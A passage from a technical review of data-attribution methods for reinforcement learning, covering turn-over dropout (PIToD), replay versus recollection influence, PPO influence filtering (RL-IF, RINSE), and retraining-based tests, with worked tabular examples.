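The supervised half of the method is well supported for models that train briefly at low learning rates, but the half specific to critics has almost no support. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* lists reinforcement learning among the settings where its findings remain untested. The closest published method is RL-IF, in which Liu and colleagues unroll PPO's policy updates, but their recursion has no term for bootstrapped targets. The backward pass with a target network, its combination with Adam, and the adapted versions of SOURCE and the Gauss–Newton method all follow from published formulas by short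 derivations, but no experiments appear to compare any of them with retraining on a deep critic. Hiraoka and colleagues did estimate the influence of experiences on deep Q-functions, but by switching off parts of the network rather than tracing gradients.

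## Estimating the influence of replayed experiences with dropout masks

In Policy Iteration with Turn-over Dropout (PIToD), Hiraoka and colleagues train only a random half of the agent's network on each experience, so the other half approximates a network that never trained on it. Comparing the two halves needs no retraining or gradients, so one training run yields an influence score for every experience in the replay buffer. The main doubt is that bootstrapped targets can carry an experience's reward into the half that was not trained on it.

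### Turn-over dropout for classifiers

*Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance* (Kobayashi, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) introduced turn-over dropout for supervised learning. Ordinary dropout switches off a new random part of a network at every update to reduce overfitting. Turn-over dropout instead assigns each training item one random mask and applies it whenever that item comes up, so the parameters it switches off never receive the item's gradient. The flipped mask switches on exactly those parameters. The method estimates an item's influence on a prediction as the loss under its flipped mask minus the loss under its own mask, which takes two forward passes. The program can regenerate the masks from a random seed instead of storing them.

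The method took 35 seconds to score 10,000 training items against one prediction by BERT, a language model, compared with 10 minutes for influence functions. To test the scores, Kobayashi and colleagues removed the 1% of movie reviews scored as most harmful to a classifier of electronics reviews, then retrained without masks. Accuracy rose from 77.0% to 78.3%, whereas removing a random 1% gave 76.8%.

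In one experiment, masking lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 92.0% to 86.2%, and adding ordinary dropout raised it to 91.3%. The masks covered only the later layers, because masking every layer made training unstable. The early layers therefore learned from every item. Kobayashi and colleagues call the result "leaky", though they expected the effect to be small. *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation* (2021) masks all layers and treats the altered network as a proxy for the ordinary one.

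### Masks for a critic and a policy

PIToD gives experience i a mask mᵢ and a flipped mask wᵢ = 1 − mᵢ. Let θ be the critic's parameters, θ̄ those of the target network and η the step size. The critic's update on experience i is

θ ← θ + η[r + γQ(s′, a′; θ̄, mᵢ) − Q(s, a; θ, mᵢ)]∇Q(s, a; θ, mᵢ)

The policy chooses a′ under the same mask, so mᵢ applies to all three networks. The policy update changes the half of the policy that mᵢ leaves on, to raise the value that the corresponding half of the critic gives to its action. The agent collects data with the full policy.

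For any measure L of the critic or policy, the estimated effect of deleting experience i is

L(Q with wᵢ, π with wᵢ) − L(Q, π)

The second term uses the full networks. Replacing them with the halves that trained on experience i gives a sharper contrast. L can be the value at one state, the estimated return, or the TD error. Because the later experiences are unchanged, the formula estimates a replay counterfactual.

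An engineer can choose L after training, but must settle three other things beforehand:

- **The unit of attribution.** Hiraoka and colleagues gave each group of 5,000 consecutive experiences a single mask. If one crash looks suspicious later, the masks cannot separate it from the other 4,999 experiences in its group.
- **What the masks switch off.** Masking individual parameters hurt learning, so the researchers built each policy and critic from 20 small networks and switched whole networks on or off. They also added layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within a layer. The version with both changes earned the highest returns in every task.
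- **The dropout rate.** They chose 0.5 because it minimises the expected agreement between two random masks.

PIToD therefore cannot explain an already trained critic, and its scores describe the masked learner rather than ordinary SAC, the algorithm it modifies. Hiraoka and colleagues acknowledge that a dropout rate of 0.5 often degrades learning. They compare four masked versions but no unmasked one, so the comparison does not show how much the masks reduce performance.

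Hiraoka, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2023) presented an earlier version of the method in *Which Experiences Are Influential for Your Agent?*. Hiraoka withdrew that preprint because of an error that affected its main results.

### One training run instead of 300

The researchers tested PIToD on four simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid. In Humanoid, training and scoring for 300 epochs of 5,000 steps took about 1.4 × 10⁵ seconds, or about 1.6 days, though they round this to one day. They estimate that leave-one-out would take more than 4 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 462 days.

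The 462 days is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the time per update by the number of updates, since nobody ran the retraining. It covers retraining without each of 300 groups in turn, at about a day and a half per run. Deleting single experiences would take 5,000 times as long. But retraining without a few groups is feasible, and it would have shown whether the masks identify the influential ones. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* makes this kind of comparison for agents that learn from their latest data, and reports a strong correlation between its scores and the effects of retraining on fixed data.

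### What the sign test measures

Hiraoka and colleagues checked accuracy through self-influence, the effect of a group on the agent's fit to that same group. For the critic, this is the squared TD error of the flipped half minus that of the half that trained on the group. It should be positive, because only the latter has learned to fit those targets. For the policy, they did the same subtraction with the values the critic gives to the two halves' actions, and the result should be negative.

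| Task | Critic: share with the expected sign | Policy: share with the expected sign |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | over 90% | over 70% |
| Walker2d | over 90% | over 80% |
| Ant | over 90% | over 80% |
| Humanoid | over 90% | over 90% |

They compare these shares with a chance rate of 50%. That baseline is too low for the critic, because the test computes the target with the half that trained on the group. Suppose both halves had trained on an experience but learned slightly different values, as separate networks do. If the first half estimates 49 and computes a target of 50, and the second half estimates 46, the squared errors are 1 and 16. The self-influence is then 15, which has the expected sign even though both halves trained on the same data.

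A fairer baseline would score each experience with a new random mask that was not used in training. Both halves of the network would then have trained on the experience about equally, so the share of positive scores would measure how often the sign is right by chance. Even a share well above that baseline would not establish that the scores have the right size or are right for other states.

### How a reward crosses to the other half

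The three-state chain shows what can go wrong. Leave out transition d, so that c carries the only information about the reward at s₃. Build the critic from four blocks, each a table that starts at zero, and let the output be the average of the blocks that are switched on. Transition c trains blocks 1 and 2, and b trains blocks 2 and 3. After convergence the values are:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Full critic | Blocks 3 and 4, which never trained on c |
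|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(s₃) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| V(s₂) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

PIToD is correct at s₃, where the flipped half gives 0, as a critic retrained without c would. At s₂, however, it gives c no influence, although retraining without c would lower the value from 0.225 to 0. The target for b is 0.9 times the average of blocks 2 and 3 at s₃, and block 2 has learned the reward there. Training on b therefore moves block 3's value at s₂ to 0.45, even though block 3 never trained on c. As a result, the flipped half and the full critic agree at s₂. The frozen-target formula also gives c no influence there, but for a different reason.

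The score depends on the random masks. If b had trained blocks 1 and 2, as c did, the score at s₂ would have been exactly right.

Hiraoka and colleagues recognise that targets could carry influence this way. Their proof that the flipped half is free of an experience's influence rules this out by assuming that the half that trains on an experience is "dominantly influenced" by it, and that all other experiences contribute negligibly. In the chain, the target for b would then contain nothing from c.

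The assumption conflicts with how the method trains. With 20 blocks and a dropout rate of 0.5, each block trains on about half of Humanoid's 300 groups, and any ten blocks train on almost all of them. If one group dominated each half, every target would come from a critic that had learned from only 5,000 experiences. The flipped half would also be a poor substitute for a critic trained on the other 299 groups.

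The leak need not be permanent. If many groups with different masks all contain transition b, the only values that fit every target are 0.9 in blocks 1 and 2 and 0 in blocks 3 and 4, and these values give the correct score. Training can take a long time to reach them, because gradient descent on 20 such blocks learns what they have in common about 21 times as fast as the differences between them. In a real buffer, each group also comes from a different stage of the agent's behaviour, so few groups may cover the same step. Hiraoka and colleagues did not measure how much influence leaks in practice.

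A second leak also affects supervised learning. If we put d back, with its reward of 0, and train blocks 2 and 3 on it, block 3 has to go negative to bring their average down to 0, because training on c has raised block 2's estimate of V(s₃). The four blocks end at 1.33, 0.67, −0.67 and 0. The reward in c has therefore pushed the estimate from the half without c down to −0.33, below the 0 that a critic retrained without c would give.

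### Masks that resemble each other

Flipping one group's mask can also remove much of another group's influence. At a dropout rate of 0.5, two random masks are as likely to agree on more than half of their 20 settings as on less than half, although Hiraoka and colleagues describe agreement on more than half as very unlikely. Among 300 groups, a typical group has one or two others whose masks match its own on at least 16 settings. The part of the network that the flipped mask keeps has also learned little from those groups, so some of their influence is included in the score of the group whose mask was flipped.

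The researchers looked for such links by correlating the groups' influences over ten runs, and found that the average correlation fell towards zero as training went on. But if each run draws new masks, two groups that overlap in one run will usually not overlap in the next, so the correlation would not reveal these links. In Hopper, lowering the dropout rate raised the correlation between influences on return, but did not significantly affect the scores for the critic's and the policy's training objectives.

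### Why old experiences score highest

As training went on, the critic's self-influence concentrated in the oldest groups. Hiraoka and colleagues interpret this as primacy bias, the tendency of an agent to overfit its earliest experiences. The policy showed no clear pattern of this kind.

The oldest experiences have also been replayed far more often. The learner drew 1,024 experiences for every step in the environment, and the buffer was large enough to keep everything. With uniform sampling from a growing buffer, an experience from the first of 300 epochs is used about 5,800 times by the end, compared with about 710 times for one from halfway through. Old states may also have few substitutes, if the current policy no longer visits them. Both explanations would produce high self-influence even if learning something first had no special effect. An experiment that equalised the number of replays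 could separate the two explanations.

The finding means that data from an early, poor policy can still affect the critic's values long after the agent has stopped behaving that way. Self-influence measures only the critic's fit to the old data, so it does not identify which other values those data affect.

### Switching off harmful experiences

Hiraoka and colleagues then used the scores to repair agents that had learned badly. Every 50,000 steps, they ran the flipped policy for each group in the simulator and picked the one with the highest return. For the critic, they picked the flipped half with the smallest gap between Q-values and observed returns, which they call Q-estimation bias. They did this in ten training runs per task and focused on the two worst:

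- In Hopper, the average return rose from about 1,000 to more than 3,000. Walker2d also improved.
- In Humanoid, the bias late in training fell from about 30 to about 20. Ant's bias also fell.

Return also improved when the masks were added to an agent with extra dropout in its critic and to one that resets its networks every 100,000 steps.

These gains are large, but they are weak evidence that the deleted experiences caused the poor performance. By the end of a Hopper run there are 125 flipped policies, each with about half the blocks of the full one. The best of them may beat the full policy by chance, especially in a run chosen because the full policy did badly. Testing 125 random halves of the blocks, unconnected to any group, would show how much of the gain comes from this selection. Hiraoka and colleagues also did not retrain an agent without the harmful group, though Kobayashi and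 colleagues ran that test with their reviews.

Finding the best policy also takes up to 3 million extra simulator steps, twice as many as the longest training runs used, whereas scores based on the TD error need no new data.

### Planted rewards

The most informative experiment tests the method on experiences known to be corrupted. Halfway through training in eight other simulated tasks, the agent encountered 5,000 experiences whose rewards the researchers had reversed and multiplied by 100. These experiences had strong self-influence in the critic in every task except humanoid-run. Rewards that large are easy to find without attribution, so any useful method should pass this test.

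The scores for Q-estimation bias are the opposite. The planted experiences looked helpful, meaning that the flipped half, which never trained on them, had a larger bias than the full critic. Other experiences in the buffer looked harmful instead. Hiraoka and colleagues suggest that the planted rewards hindered learning from the rest of the data. The second leak in the chain would produce the same result, because blocks that train alongside the corrupted ones learn overestimates that offset the corrupted blocks' underestimates. These errors partly cancel in the full critic, but the flipped half has only the overestimates.

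Switching off the group with the worst score still reduced the bias in six of the eight tasks, and return improved most in fish-swim. But the planted experiences received scores that marked them as helpful, so this probably switched off ordinary data and left the corrupted rewards in place. An engineer who used these scores to clean the buffer would risk removing ordinary data and keeping the corrupted rewards too.

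## Attribution when the agent collects its own data

The methods so far estimate the effect of removing an experience while leaving all later data unchanged. But an online agent fills its buffer by acting, and each experience changes how it acts afterwards. Without that experience, it would have visited other states and recorded other rewards. Attribution for such an agent can therefore assume neither fixed labels, because the targets are bootstrapped, nor a fixed dataset.

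Suppose an agent chooses between two actions in each episode. The risky action gives a reward of 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, and the safe action always gives 0.3. The critic's value for an action is the average of its recorded rewards. Before any rewards are recorded, the value is 0.5 for the risky action and 0.3 for the safe one. The agent always takes the action with the higher value, so it tries the risky action first. Suppose that attempt gives 0. The risky action's value drops to 0, the agent takes the safe action in every later episode, and the critic's estimate for the risky action stays wrong.

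The estimate of how much that one record lowered the value of the risky action depends on whether the agent collects new data after we delete the record. If we only replay the rest of the log, the value stays at the critic's starting value of 0.5, because the log contains no other risky attempt. If we let the agent carry on, it tries the risky action again. With probability 0.9 it gets a reward of 1, and the critic goes on to learn a value near 0.9. Otherwise the agent gives up again with a value of 0. The average value is about 0.81, so the record lowered the value by 0.5 by the first measure and by about 0.81 by the second.

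### Replay and recollection

Rege gives both measures a precise form. In each round t, the learner has parameters θₜ and draws an interaction zₜ from a distribution that depends on θₜ and the history so far. It then updates its parameters, normally giving the update a weight of 1. To attribute an outcome to the interaction in round t, the analyst changes only that round's weight, to 1 + ε. At ε = −1, the learner still records the interaction but learns nothing from it. F is the quantity to explain, such as V(s) under the final parameters.

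- The replay influence is the rate at which F changes with ε when all later interactions stay as recorded.
- The recollection influence is the rate at which the expected value of F changes with ε when the history stays fixed up to and including round t, and the altered learner draws everything after that afresh.

The recollection influence has to fix the history at exactly this point, because fixing the later rounds too would turn it into replay. If it fixed less, it would average over all the interactions that could have happened in round t, and the result would no longer be specific to this record.

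The two are linked by the product rule, since the expected value of F is a sum over possible continuations c of probability times outcome:

recollection influence = E[replay influence] + Σ Q̇(c)F(c)

Q̇(c) is the rate at which the probability of continuation c changes with ε, and F(c) is the outcome if the original learner trains on c. The second term is zero for an offline dataset because the learner cannot affect which data come next. It is also zero if every continuation leads to the same outcome, because the changes in probability sum to zero. The gap is large when the record changes which data the agent collects and those data affect F.

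### A record with opposite effects

Rege proves that the two influences can have opposite signs, using a two-round bandit (a task with one repeated choice). The agent pulls arm 1 with probability p and arm 0 otherwise. A rewarded pull of arm 1 adds η/p to the log-odds of p, and a rewarded pull of arm 0 subtracts η/(1 − p). An unrewarded pull does not change p.

The proof covers a range of settings, and one of them can be worked out in full. Arm 1 always pays 1, and arm 0 pays 1 with probability 0.9. In the first round p is 0.25, the agent pulls arm 1 and gets the reward, and the update moves p to 0.5. In the second round η is 1.5. F is the final value of p. The second round can go three ways:

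| Second round | Probability | Final p | Replay influence of the first record |
|---|---|---|---|
| arm 1, reward | 0.50 | 0.953 | −0.025 |
| arm 0, reward | 0.45 | 0.047 | −0.025 |
| arm 0, no reward | 0.05 | 0.500 | +0.275 |

The average replay influence is −0.010, so by this measure the record made the agent slightly less likely to choose the better arm. This happens because of the division by p. More weight on the first record raises p before the second round, which makes the next upward step smaller and the next downward step larger. At η = 1.5, these changes outweigh the initial increase in p.

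Recollection adds a second effect, because a higher p makes the agent more likely to pull arm 1 again. Pulling arm 1 leads to a final p of 0.953, compared with an average of 0.093 after arm 0. This effect contributes +0.236, bringing the total to +0.226. An engineer who cleaned the data by replay influence would remove the record from which the agent learned which arm was better.

Rege also describes the reversal informally, as a case where the first pull earns nothing and the lack of reward steers the agent to the better arm. This explanation doesn't fit the update rule here, because an unrewarded pull has no effect at any weight. The proof uses a rewarded pull and is sound.

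### Why replay information is not enough

Rege proves that more replay does not in general determine the second term, the recollection influence, even if the analyst knows the probability of every possible continuation under the original learner and can replay the altered learner through each one.

The counterexample has two rounds. After the first, the learner's parameter θ is 0 if the first record has its normal weight and ε if it has weight 1 + ε. The second round's outcome is 1 with probability σ(κθ), where σ is the logistic function and κ is a property of the environment. The final parameter equals this outcome. At the normal weight θ is 0, so the outcome is 1 half the time for every κ. In any replay the final parameter equals the recorded outcome, so the first record has no replay influence. But its recollection influence is κ/4, which can be any number. Someone who only replays the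 recorded data therefore cannot tell apart environments with different κ.

The missing information is how the data change when the learner changes. In this example, the environment responds directly to the learner's parameter, by an unknown rule. If the second outcome were instead the agent's own action, κ would be part of the policy, and the engineer could read it from the network.

### When logged data are enough

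That case is the one in which identification works. Rege assumes that the learner affects later data only through its choice of actions, while the states and rewards depend on the history and the actions but not on the learner's parameters. Most simulated robots fit this description, because the physics respond to the torque and not to the network that chose it. The probability of any continuation under the altered learner is then its original probability times

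Λ = Π π′(aₛ | xₛ) / π(aₛ | xₛ)

where the product runs over the later rounds, xₛ is the state, and π′ and π are the altered and original policies at that point. The expected outcome with the altered weight is the average of ΛF over continuations of the original run, with F computed after replaying the altered learner. This is importance sampling, applied to the agent's own training history.

The result requires a known update rule, a known policy, and an F that the analyst can compute from the data. A critic's value at a chosen state meets the last condition because it depends only on the final parameters. The formula also requires overlap, meaning that the original learner must have had some chance of producing every continuation that the altered one could produce. The greedy agent in the two-action example violates this condition because it never tries the risky action after its first bad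 result. Even a thousand reruns of the original agent would therefore provide no data on what that action would have yielded afterward.

Even with overlap, the answer is identified from the distribution of training runs, and a single run is only one draw from that distribution. The importance weights also vary more as runs get longer. If the altered policy's probabilities differ from the original's by about 1% at each of 1,000 later actions, a typical weight differs from 1 by a factor of about 1.4. If they differ by 10%, the factor is about 24.

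Identification from logs also fails if the environment responds to the learner in a way the logs don't record. One example is a curriculum that sets harder tasks as the learner progresses, using a rule nobody logged. The analyst then has to rerun the training.

### When replay is close enough

Replay becomes accurate when the learning rate η is small. For the bandit, Rege shows that the gap between the two influences shrinks in proportion to η², provided that p stays between some c and 1 − c. The replay influence itself shrinks only in proportion to η, so the gap becomes negligible relative to it when η is small enough.

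How small the learning rate must be depends on the length of training. With a constant learning rate η and n rounds left, the bound on the gap is n²η/(4c²) times the largest possible replay influence. For c = 0.1 and η = 0.001, this ratio is already 0.9 at n = 6. The real gap may be far smaller than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a small gap for a run of several hundred rounds.

The analyst can also let the altered learner influence the data for L further rounds, then return to the original data distribution while the altered learner keeps training. L = 0 gives replay and the largest L gives full recollection. Rege derives the exact error for each L as a sum with one term per omitted round. A term is large only if the record's effect on the parameters has lasted until that round, the data distribution is sensitive to the parameters, and the outcome depends on what the agent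 collects there. This gives a way to interpret methods that cover only a short stretch of training.

### One round of PPO

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is an on-policy algorithm that works in rounds. In each round, the agent collects a buffer of records with its current policy, uses the critic to estimate an advantage Â for each record, and then makes several passes over the buffer in small batches. The policy update raises the average of ρÂ, where ρ is the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO limits the gain from moving ρ beyond a narrow range, usually 0.8 to 1.2.

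Hu and colleagues avoid the problem of later data by attributing within one round, where the buffer is fixed. They score each record with TracIn, counting only that round's training steps, and a positive score means the record pushed the output f up. For f they use either log π(a | s), the log-probability of a particular action in a particular state, or the surrogate for return described earlier. The surrogate uses the policy at the start of the round as the reference and the round's buffer as the test data.

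With the first choice, they followed how a simulated car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the top records paired slowing down with a positive advantage, or another action with a negative one, regardless of the state. Later, the top records came from similar traffic situations. Near convergence, most scores were close to zero and noisy, so a behaviour the agent has finished learning is hard to trace in this way.

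The second choice led to the finding mentioned earlier, that the most harmful records tend to have inaccurate advantages. Hu and colleagues measured the errors in FrozenLake by comparing each Â with an estimate from many simulated trajectories. The errors were often large, with some poor moves given high positive advantages and some good moves given negative ones.

These errors come from the critic. PPO normally computes advantages with generalised advantage estimation, which adds up TD errors along the episode:

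Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

If the critic overestimates a state's value by 1, the advantage for the record leaving that state is too low by 1, so a good action there can look bad. With the experiment's settings of γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the advantage for the record arriving in the state is too high by only 0.05. An underestimate reverses these errors and can make a poor action look good. A harmful record is therefore a sign of a wrong value at its own state, but the earlier data that produced that value lie outside the round the method examines.

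The critic also affects the test, because the surrogate for return uses the same estimated advantages as the training objective. A score therefore measures how well a record agrees with the rest of the buffer. Scattered errors stand out, but if the critic is wrong across a whole region, the affected records would agree with one another and might not stand out. Hu and colleagues argue that the combined signal is reliable as long as PPO is improving overall. In one round of the driving task where PPO got worse, removing the records with negative scores did not help.

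They also tried discarding records directly by the error in each record's advantage, without influence scores. In FrozenLake this worked about as well. In MiniGrid, where the agent crosses an empty room to reach a goal and there are many more possible states, it did worse than ordinary PPO, possibly because the agent revisited too few states to give reliable estimates of the true advantages.

### Where PPO's critic gets its labels

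PPO computes the critic's labels at the same time as the advantages. In the usual implementation the label for a state is the old critic's value plus the advantage, which equals the λ-return. As Hu and colleagues describe, the buffer stores the values and advantages before the updates begin. The labels stay fixed while the critic trains on them, so within one round attribution is ordinary regression, and the frozen-target methods from supervised learning apply. (An implementation that recomputes the labels between passes would bring bootstrapping inside the round.)

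Bootstrapping enters between rounds, when the new critic computes the next labels. The process resembles FQE, except that each round has new data. Suppose every round records one episode through the three-state chain, with transitions a, b and c, and a table of values fits its labels exactly. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.95 the values develop as follows:

| Round | V(s₁) | Part from this round's reward | Part from the previous round's reward |
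|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.808 | 0.731 | 0.077 |

The limit is 0.81, so on such a short task the latest buffer accounts for nearly all of the value. It accounts for much less when the reward is far away. With λ = 0.95, the λ-return includes about 20 steps of rewards on average before it relies on the old critic. If a reward is 200 steps away, less than 0.01% of its discounted value reaches the estimate after one round, and about half after ten. Almost all of that estimate comes from buffers that PPO has already discarded. An engineer who may want to trace values later should save each round's buffer, the critic at the start of the round and the order of the batches.

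A critic in PPO estimates the value of the current policy, so if removing a record changes the policy, V(s) after recollection describes a different agent. A lower value could mean that the critic has become more accurate or that the agent has become worse. To find out whether a record misled the critic, the analyst should hold the policy fixed and replay. Recollection is suited to finding out what the agent would have become without the record.

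### Following a record across rounds

RL-IF, the method of Liu and colleagues, extends attribution beyond a single round of PPO. Its counterfactual removes one use of a record from one batch and lets the agent collect its later data afresh. The method estimates the result by unrolled differentiation, with an extra term for the change in the data. Let Δ be the shift in the policy's parameters. It starts as (η/b)∇ℓ(θ, z), the update that the record would have caused, with the sign reversed because the record is now missing. During the rest of that round each step multiplies it by I − ηH, as in supervised learning, where H is the average Hessian of the loss ℓ on the batch. In later rounds there is a second term:

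Δ ← (I − ηH)Δ − (η/b) Σ ∇ℓ(θ, xᵢ)[∇log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) · Δ⁰]

Δ⁰ is the shift at the start of that round, when the policy collected the data. The bracket estimates how much more or less likely the shifted policy was to produce record xᵢ, and the sum adjusts that record's gradient accordingly. Liu and colleagues call the first term the optimisation effect and the second the sampling effect. One backward pass through training gives a score for every record.

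The sampling term is a first-order version of the ratio Λ, so RL-IF uses the policy's own probabilities, which replay lacks. It therefore does not conflict with Rege's impossibility proof. In practice, however, the method replaces the probability of the pair (s, a) with the probability of taking action a in state s. That accounts for the different actions a shifted policy would take in the recorded states, but not for the different states it would reach.

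### How large is the sampling effect?

Liu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots over two consecutive rounds. They removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 records, retrained 32 times without each subset using fresh data, and computed the LDS:

| Score | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF, optimisation effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
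| RL-IF, both effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

RL-IF beats TracIn on both robots, but the differences are only one to two standard errors with three random seeds. Adding the sampling effect makes practically no difference, and Liu and colleagues conclude that one can usually leave it out.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. An LDS of 0.19 means that the scores account for about 4% of the variation in the subsets' ranks. The rest may be noise from retraining, but it may also include a sampling effect that the approximate term fails to capture. On fixed buffers, where there is no sampling effect, RL-IF correlated strongly with the true effects of removing single records over one to five rounds. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier workshop paper, also holds the buffers fixed, and defines its target with rollouts from a later, better policy. Both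 results show that replay influence is predictable, but not how much it differs from influence when the agent collects its data again.

The theory behind the conclusion does not cover Ant. The theorem that bounds the sampling effect assumes a learning rate that shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds since the record. It also requires the product of the number of steps per round, the learning rate and the largest curvature of the loss to be below 1. Ant's training takes at least 20 steps per round at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, and the measured curvature is about 2,400, so the product is at least about 4.8.

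In FrozenLake the sampling effect did seem to matter. The correlation with the true effects of removing records was 0.69 with both the sampling and optimisation effects, 0.46 with the optimisation effect alone and 0.54 for TracIn, though the last two have standard errors of about 0.16. The FrozenLake experiment used a learning rate 50 times that of the robot experiments and had a much flatter loss, so a single record moves the policy further. FrozenLake also gives a reward only at the goal, so what the agent can learn depends on whether it gets there.

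This agrees with Rege's analysis, in which large steps and strongly differing outcomes widen the gap. Two rounds are also a short time for changes in the data to build up. The expected relationship in different settings is:

| Setting | Replay compared with recollection |
|---|---|
| Offline dataset | identical |
| Small steps, a policy that keeps trying all actions, a few rounds | close |
| Large steps, sparse rewards or early exploration | may differ in size and even in sign |
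| Greedy agent that abandons an action | the log lacks the data that recollection would produce |
| Environment that responds to the learner by an unrecorded route | no log can settle the difference |

In the last two settings only a rerun gives the recollection effect.

### Filtering out harmful records

Liu and colleagues use the scores to improve training, in a procedure they call RINSE:

1. Run ordinary PPO for up to five rounds, stopping early if the return falls.
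2. Score every record from these rounds by its effect on the last policy, using only the optimisation effect.
3. Discard the worst of the records that score as harmful. In four of the six tasks this means the worst 10% of them, and in the other two 5% and 50%.
4. Go back to the starting policy and retrain on the remaining records, without collecting new ones.

On six tasks, RINSE needed on average 42.8% fewer rollouts than PPO to reach the same performance, though the figures for the individual tasks average 44%. By the same measure, the filter of Hu and colleagues, which looks at one round at a time, saved about 32%, so much of the gain does not depend on tracing influence across rounds. RINSE also has to train twice and compute the scores, so it reduced running time by only about 12% on average, and on two tasks it took longer than PPO.

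The largest gain in final performance was on Ant, where the peak return reached 1,643 (standard error 409), compared with 734 for PPO and 862 for the one-round filter. Windows longer than about five rounds brought no further benefit. On HalfCheetah, discarding half or more of the harmful records gave worse performance than discarding none.

RINSE acts on replay effects because step 4 retrains on stored buffers. Its success shows that dropping records with bad replay scores helps over a window of a few rounds, after which the improved policy collects new data. The gains are weaker evidence that any single score is accurate, because a filter can work well if it removes mostly bad records, even if it ranks them poorly and misjudges many.

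### What the recursion leaves out for a critic

Removing a record also changes the critic, which then computes different advantages and labels in every later round. RL-IF as computed omits this effect because its Hessian term differentiates the loss with each record's advantage held constant, and its sampling term changes only how likely each record is. Liu and colleagues do not discuss this effect. The target that RL-IF explains depends only on the policy, and the target's reference advantages are also constants.

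The chain rule supplies the missing terms. Let Δ now be the shift in the critic's parameters at the start of a round. The label of record i then shifts by

dyᵢ = γ(1 − λ) Σⱼ (γλ)ʲ ∇V(sᵢ₊ⱼ₊₁) · Δ

with j running from 0 over the rest of the episode, and the advantage shifts by dÂᵢ = dyᵢ − ∇V(sᵢ) · Δ. Each critic update in the round gains (η/b) Σ dyᵢ∇V(sᵢ), and each policy update gains (η/b) Σ dÂᵢ∇ρᵢ. At λ = 0 the first of these is the bootstrapping term from the gradient-tracing recursion, with the old critic in place of the target network. At λ = 1, with complete episodes, the labels are observed returns and dyᵢ is zero.

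These terms can be large. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, raising the old critic by 1 in every state raises the labels in a long episode by about 0.83 and lowers the advantages by about 0.17. Raising it by 1 in a single state leaves the labels of records in that state unchanged and lowers their advantages by 1. An explanation of V(s) across several rounds therefore needs the first term. Without the second, it would miss how earlier data produce the wrong advantages that Hu and colleagues found in the most harmful records.

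In the tabular chain with fixed episodes, a recursion without these terms would assign c zero influence on V(s₁) after any number of rounds, for the same reason that the frozen-target formula does. No published experiment appears to test a version of the recursion for PPO that includes these terms.

### Language-model fine-tuning

Developers also use PPO to fine-tune language models, with a prompt as the state and the generated text as the actions. Hu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both applied their filters while training GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, to write less toxic text. The one-round filter cut total running time to about a quarter of ordinary PPO's. In Liu and colleagues' study, RINSE was more than three times as fast as PPO and more than twice as fast as the one-round filter.

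Rege lists several related methods for language models, which differ in what they remove and what they hold fixed. One measures how removing a training sample changes the final reward, another estimates influence from stored responses without generating new ones, and a third filters whole responses out of PPO's buffer.

This setting often satisfies the conditions for identification from logs. The prompts usually come from a fixed dataset and a fixed model computes the reward, so the learner affects later data only through the text it generates, and the probability of every token is known. The difficulty is that the product Λ has one factor for every token of every later response.

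## Testing whether an attribution is right

One can check a ranked list of influential transitions by removing some of them, retraining the critic and comparing the changes in the critic with the scores. The check can also go wrong. Researchers who tested influence functions on classifiers disagreed for years about whether the scores or the tests were at fault, and that dispute explains many of the precautions in the procedure.

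### What retraining tests found in classifiers

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining on image classifiers of many sizes. The estimates were fairly accurate in small, shallow networks and often wrong in deep, wide ones. Their accuracy also depended on weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and on the choice of test image.

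Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated part of this work on a dataset of 150 flowers, with 50 runs per network size, and found that size had no significant effect on the accuracy of influence estimates. On image data the estimates were still poor for larger networks, but they suspected that the test was at fault. The test removes an item and continues training from the finished parameters instead of starting from scratch. In a small digit classifier, the loss on the test data jumped during this extra training. The network had probably left its original minimum, so the measured effect included a change unrelated to the removed item. Rank correlation could also be misleading, since it was 0.85 for two networks although the predicted changes matched the actual ones in only one of them.

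Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch between influence-function estimates and retraining into five parts. Most of it came from three: influence functions describe continued training, not training from scratch, the damping term that makes the Hessian invertible keeps the parameters near their old values, and real training stops before the minimum. The other two, the linear approximation and the inexact solution of the linear system, usually contributed at most a tenth as much.

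They concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response. This is how the model would change if one training item lost its weight while all predictions stayed close to those of the trained model. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the proximal Bregman response as a classical remedy for the original formula's poor results in practice.

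Matching the proximal response is often the wrong test for a critic, because a score can match it perfectly and still fail to trace a value to its reward. In the three-state chain, the proximal response keeps the other predictions close to their old values, so removing c changes V(s₃) but not V(s₂) or V(s₁), just as with frozen targets.

### Step 1: fix the counterfactual and retrain

The analyst first writes down the three choices that Rege separates: what to remove, what happens to later data, and what to measure. For questions about the critic alone, the policy should stay fixed.

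The critic must then train from scratch and compute its own targets. Two shortcuts give different answers in the chain:

| Deleted transition | Change in V(s₁), logged targets | Own targets, continuing from the trained critic | Own targets, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.405 | 0 | −0.405 |
| b | 0 | 0 | −0.405 |
| c | 0 | −0.405 | −0.405 |
| d | 0 | +0.405 | +0.405 |

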